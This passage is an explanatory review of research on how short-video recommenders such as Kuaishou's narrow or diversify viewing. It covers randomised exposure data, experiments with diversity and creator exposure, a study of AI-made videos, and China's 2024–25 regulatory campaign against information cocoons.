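Kuaishou sorts videos into categories at three levels, so a panda video comes under "Animals", then "Wild animals", then "Panda". For each week that someone used the app, the researchers counted how many of the narrowest categories appeared (coverage) and calculated the entropy across the 36 broadest categories. They did this both for the videos Kuaishou showed and for those the person watched at least halfway through.

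Both measures rose for about two months. Coverage then fell, and entropy fell for all but the most active users, for whom it stayed about the same.

The fall in coverage is hard to interpret because coverage depends on how much people watch. Someone who picks at random from 100 equally appealing categories will cover about 63 in 100 videos, but only about 40 in 50. The researchers grouped people by how many weeks they were active, not by how much they watched each week, so some of the decline may reflect lighter use. Entropy is less sensitive to how much people watch, so its fall is better evidence of narrowing.

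People also watched a narrower range of videos than Kuaishou showed them. This was almost inevitable for coverage, since nobody can watch more categories than they are shown.

The researchers found almost no link between how varied someone's viewing was and how well Kuaishou personalised their feed, measured by the share of recommended videos that person watched. However, they measured variety by dividing entropy by its maximum for the number of categories the person had watched. On this scale, someone who splits their time equally between two categories scores 1, the maximum, while someone who spends half their time on one category and divides the rest equally among nine others scores only 0.78.

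Age, gender, type of city and phone price together explained only about 1% of the differences between people. What they watched mattered slightly more. Viewing tended to narrow when people moved towards games and to broaden when they moved towards "Life" videos, but both correlations were weak. None of this shows what caused the narrowing. New users may have tried many subjects before settling on the ones they liked.

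### What random videos reveal about taste

Kuaishou has also collected data that can help separate people's tastes from the recommender's choices. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with one picked at random from a pool of 7,583, without users knowing, from 22 April to 8 May 2022. The published data include about 1.2 million showings of these random videos to 27,285 people, along with 322 million ordinary recommendations to the same people over a month.

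The invented figures below show why this helps. They describe a group of people with similar viewing histories.

| | Recommended videos | Watched | Random videos | Watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Cooking | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |

The random videos, which the recommender did not choose, show that the group is three times as likely to watch a typical football video as a typical cooking one. The recommended videos alone suggest that the group likes both equally, because the recommender picked only the most promising cooking videos.

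*Are You Really "Watching" Short Videos?*, an unsigned analysis of a smaller version of the data with about 1,000 users, reports that people watched 26.1% of recommended videos at length, compared with 8.4% of random ones. Personalisation doesn't explain the whole gap, because a recommender also avoids videos that hardly anyone likes. Even if everyone got the same list of popular videos, they would probably watch a larger share of it at length than of a random selection.

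Researchers can isolate taste by comparing how different people respond to the same videos shown at random. If people who usually watch football are much more likely than others to watch a match clip shown this way, the recommender's choice of audience can't explain the difference.

The average person in the data saw only about 43 random videos, too few to measure an individual's taste across dozens of categories. Gao and colleagues also left out anyone who saw fewer than ten, which removed most of the roughly 200,000 people in the original sample. Those who remained were probably heavier users than average.

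### Experiments that added variety

In *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues tested three ways of adding variety on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users. The tests lasted 3 to 13 days and involved more than ten million people.

- Exploration occasionally lowered the ranking of a category the person had been watching a lot, and raised one that a model predicted they might want next.
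- Category correction divided each video's predicted chance of a long view by the average for its category.
- Spacing favoured lists in which nearby videos differed from each other.

Category correction is the least obvious of these. Suppose people watch 40% of film clips at length and 20% of gardening videos. The recommender predicts that one viewer has a 44% chance of watching a particular film clip at length and a 30% chance for a particular gardening video, so the film clip would normally rank first. The correction divides each prediction by the rate for its category, which gives scores of 1.1 and 1.5. The gardening video now ranks first because this viewer's chance of watching it is further above the usual rate for its category.

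The table shows the results when the platform applied each method in its main ranking stage. Repetition is the number of videos in a short run minus the number of broad categories they cover.

| | Repetition | Categories shown | Time on the app per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | −1.6% | +0.8% | −0.02% |
| Category correction | −3.3% | +3.4% | +0.14% |
| Spacing | −4.6% | −0.2% | +0.02% |

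Spacing reduced repetition the most but did not widen the range of categories. For example, it can change "football, football, cooking, cooking" to "football, cooking, football, cooking". A feed may therefore seem more varied from one minute to the next while covering the same subjects over a week.

The effects on time spent in the app were tiny. For someone who uses it for 100 minutes a day, a gain of 0.14% is about eight seconds. The researchers didn't publish margins of error, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. They also mention a gain of up to 1.167% in the text, but this seems to be a misprint for the 0.167% in their results table.

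These figures for variety cover the videos people were shown. To measure variety in what people consumed, the researchers counted the broad categories among videos that people watched properly or responded to, for instance by liking them. Category correction raised that number by 0.41%. This isn't directly comparable with the 3.4% in the table, which is based on narrower categories, but it suggests that people's viewing changed less than their feeds.

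Chen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption*, tested more varied video recommendations on a large music-streaming service. Across all users, the change didn't make viewing more diverse, and it slightly reduced the number of days on which people clicked on anything. Among active users, however, the diversity of viewing rose by 0.55% for every 1% increase in the diversity of recommendations, with no change in how much they watched.

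One possible reason is that the service had more information about active users, so it could choose unfamiliar videos that suited them. This would also help explain why untargeted mixed suggestions shortened students' sessions in the small WatchLens experiment. If so, how much variety reduces engagement depends heavily on how well a platform chooses the added subjects.

### Fewer stars, more uploads

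Platforms can also change the mix by favouring different creators. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues analysed a January 2021 experiment on a very large, unnamed video platform. The platform randomly selected 15% of the most-followed 0.3% or so of its creators and stopped recommending them to a random tenth of its users for eight days. Another tenth served as the control group.

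The researchers had data on 100,000 of these people, all of whom had watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. In the treatment group, the typical follower count of the creators people watched fell by about 26%. Viewing time fell by 1.34%, and the number of videos they uploaded rose by 2.71%. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence intervals are about −1.8% to −0.9% for viewing time and 1.4% to 4.0% for uploads, so both effects are fairly secure.

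Zeng and colleagues suggest that people who watched less had more time to make videos, or that seeing less famous creators made success look more achievable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The time explanation is more plausible than the small drop in viewing might suggest. Someone who normally watches 100 minutes a day and uploads one video a week would save 1.34 minutes a day and make one extra video every 37 weeks. Over those 37 weeks they would save nearly six hours, which is plenty of time to make a short video.

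As far as the data can show, the extra videos got about as many likes, comments and shares as the control group's. That comparison isn't strictly randomised, because the treatment affected who uploaded videos.

The researchers also modelled how people divide their time between watching and making videos. In this model, the platform would often do better to recommend less popular creators. The gain depends on how much an extra upload is worth to the platform compared with an extra minute of viewing.

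### Taking exposure from small creators, and giving it to them

In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed two experiments from 2022 on a large Asian short-video platform. One changed what viewers could see, and the other how much exposure creators got. Both concerned creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99% of the platform's creators.

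In the first experiment, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from the pool it could recommend to 4.5 million viewers. Over 11 days, these viewers watched 0.33% more than the 9.1 million viewers in a control group. As in the experiment on popular creators, people watched more when the platform favoured established creators.

Hu and colleagues also report that the removal reduced viewing among the most active users, but the standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2% to just above zero, so viewing in this group may not have fallen. These users still clearly responded differently from everyone else, whose viewing rose by about 0.4%. The number of categories the most active users watched did fall, by about 0.2%.

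The researchers explain this by saying that small creators make weaker but more varied videos. There is reasonable evidence for the difference in quality, since people watched at least 90% of the video in 16% of views of small creators' videos, compared with 36% for other creators.

The evidence on variety is much weaker. On average, a small creator's videos had an HHI across topics (a measure of concentration, where lower means more varied) of 0.10, compared with 0.15 for other creators. But this measures variety within each creator's output, not across creators. A hundred creators who each stick to a different topic would all have an HHI of 1, yet together they would cover a hundred topics.

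The averages also look too low. If each video has one topic, a creator who uploads two videos in a week has an HHI of at least 0.5. The calculation may therefore include many people who uploaded nothing, with their HHI counted as zero.

In the second experiment, the platform boosted about 480,000 small creators in its rankings for two weeks. Compared with a control group of the same size, these creators got 3.7 times as much exposure and uploaded 5.87% more videos. They replied to comments on their own videos more often, but their videos weren't longer. Likes and comments per view did not clearly change.

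The boosted creators also gained 3.9 times as many new followers as the control group. This was roughly in proportion to their extra exposure, so they gained about as many followers per showing as before.

This is direct evidence that exposure leads creators to make more videos, although a very large increase in exposure produced only a modest increase in uploads. The response might be larger over several months, as a new audience grows, or it might fade once the attention is no longer new.

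### Why tests on viewers miss changes in supply

When a platform tests a new ranking on a random subset of viewers, creators have less incentive to respond than they would after a full launch. For example, if the ranking doubles the exposure of gardening videos but only 10% of viewers get it, a gardening creator's total exposure rises by 10%, whereas a full launch would double it.

If creators respond to each proportional increase in exposure as they did in the boost experiment, the test would lead to about 0.4% more gardening videos and the full launch to about 3% more. Even the 0.4% increase wouldn't appear as a difference between the groups, because both can watch the new videos. A shared model can also make the comparison less reliable, as in the sleep-reminder test that Luo and colleagues analysed.

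The experiment on popular creators detected a change in uploads only because it counted videos that the treated viewers made themselves. It couldn't measure how the creators whose videos it withheld responded to losing part of their audience, or how other creators responded to gaining it.

Randomising creators solves that problem, but the results still depend on how many creators are boosted. The boost experiment covered a tiny fraction of the platform's creators, so the additional showings took very little exposure from anyone else. The platform couldn't give every small creator 3.7 times as much exposure, because viewers don't have that much time. If it boosted more creators, each would gain less and they would compete more with one another.

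Some of that competition could be through more lurid thumbnails, as in the game-theory model of clickbait, and counts of uploads and likes wouldn't show it.

### When AI makes volume cheap

Creators can also respond to a recommender by producing many more videos, which AI tools make much easier. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, studied the "Local Life" channel of a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. Some of the researchers work for Kuaishou. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the platform's AI video tool, and about 30% of uploads came from it.

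The researchers matched 2,497 creators who first used the tool in late March 2025 with creators who didn't use it but were similar in earlier uploads and views, followers, city and subject. Over the next two months, the AI users typically uploaded four more videos, but the two groups got about the same total number of views. This was true both for completed views and for "valid" ones, which last at least seven seconds or, for shorter videos, until the end.

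The AI users therefore got fewer views per video. To study viewers' preferences, the researchers compared 47,288 matched pairs of viewings. People were 7.6 percentage points less likely to give an AI-made video a valid view and 2.7 points less likely to finish it.

The matching didn't account for video length. AI-made videos averaged 21 seconds and the others 41. Shorter videos are usually easier to finish, so the lower completion rate is fairly strong evidence that people found the AI-made videos less appealing. People also watched them for about 0.2 seconds less, but that is weak evidence because the other videos were about twice as long.

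### How the recommender responded to AI-made videos

The recommender gave AI-made videos less exposure. In 178,854 matched pairs of videos, those made with AI typically got 59 fewer showings in their first 31 days, and their exposure tailed off about two days sooner.

The gap also changed over time. When AI-made videos became more numerous relative to human-made ones, a new AI-made video got less exposure compared with a new human-made one. When viewers became more interested in AI-made videos relative to human-made ones, the AI-made videos got more exposure. The exposure of new AI-made videos also tended to fall after AI uploads increased, but the researchers found no such pattern for human-made videos.

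Shi and colleagues conclude that the recommender limits the advantage of uploading many videos, as you would expect from a system that learns which videos people skip. However, more uploads competing for the same audience would reduce the average exposure per video under almost any ranking. Human-made videos didn't show the same pattern, which suggests that competition isn't the whole explanation, but daily figures from a single year can't establish the cause.

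The recommender's design also seems to matter. Matched users saw a smaller share of AI-made videos when the algorithm was based on the whole population's feedback than when it was based on each individual's feedback. The platform didn't randomly assign people to these algorithms, so differences between their users could explain part of the gap.

The study's other comparisons have similar limits. A restaurant might start using AI because it is about to launch a promotion, for which it would have uploaded more videos anyway. Even after matching, the AI users had uploaded slightly more videos in the previous 14 days than the other group (7.2 compared with 6.0).

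The platform's AI labels are uncertain too. The researchers ran an outside detector on a few hundred videos, and it flagged 69% of those with the label and 24% of those without it as AI-made. If every flag was correct and the detector missed AI-made videos equally often in both groups, about a third of the unlabelled videos were also made with AI. If the flags on unlabelled videos were all mistakes, none of the unlabelled videos were. Counting AI-made videos as human-made would probably make the difference in viewers' preferences look smaller than it is.

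Shi and colleagues found no detectable fall in how fully people watched videos overall as AI-made ones became more common. They didn't measure whether AI-made videos resemble each other more than human-made ones, or whether people's viewing became more alike.

### China's campaign against information cocoons

In November 2024, four Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began a campaign against problems with platforms' algorithms. They were concerned about repetitive recommendations that create information cocoons, as well as manipulated trending lists, price discrimination and the treatment of delivery workers, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). They also pressed companies to promote "healthy content", according to Katherine Li's *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese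 tech companies’ use of algorithms* (2024).

According to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*, companies had until the end of December to examine and correct their own systems, officials would check the results in January, and a fuller assessment would finish by 14 February 2025.

Cai's *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a law firm's compliance guide, summarises the official checklist. To deal with information cocoons and excessive use, platforms had to look at how users choose their interests, how they manage the labels they attach to users, whether their anti-addiction measures work, and how they protect personal information. These items mostly concern users' controls and protections, so a platform could improve all of them without making anyone's viewing more varied.

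Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, announced ten measures in January 2025 to make its algorithm and moderation more transparent. In March it opened a website explaining how its recommendations work. Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示* describes a later interactive version, in which visitors can move a slider to add random variation to a sample list and watch it become more diverse. The site had over two million visits in less than a year, but using it doesn't change the visitor's own Douyin feed.

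By May 2025, Douyin also let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping platform, added a similar tool and an "Explore More" button. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, reports that the regulator said Kuaishou, Bilibili, Weibo and WeChat had also improved user choice, content diversity and transparency. The article gives no details of their changes. An official acknowledged that some of the new features didn't work well and that feeds still fell short of public expectations.

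Some of the figures that platforms have published don't measure how varied recommendations are. At a forum hosted by the regulator in March 2025, Weibo's chief executive reported that the number of top-ten trending topics run by media organisations had risen by 90% in the second half of 2024, according to Li, Lei and Zhou in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法*. If more people see the same official stories, their feeds become more alike, even if each person sees a wider range of subjects.

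As of late 2026, no independent study appears to have measured whether the regulator's campaign made feeds or viewing more diverse. In May 2025, researchers at Peking University registered a randomised trial, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (2025), in the AEA's registry of trials. It tests whether information can persuade people to turn personalisation off, so its results, which don't seem to be public, wouldn't measure what the campaign achieved.

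Optional controls may have little effect on the average feed. If 2% of users adjust their preferences and their viewing becomes 20% more diverse, average diversity rises by only 0.4%. Platforms could measure the effect by withholding the new controls from a random group of users and comparing what that group watches with what other users watch. Repeating the 2021 study of new Kuaishou users would be easier, but a different result could be due to other changes since then, including in the supply of AI-made videos.
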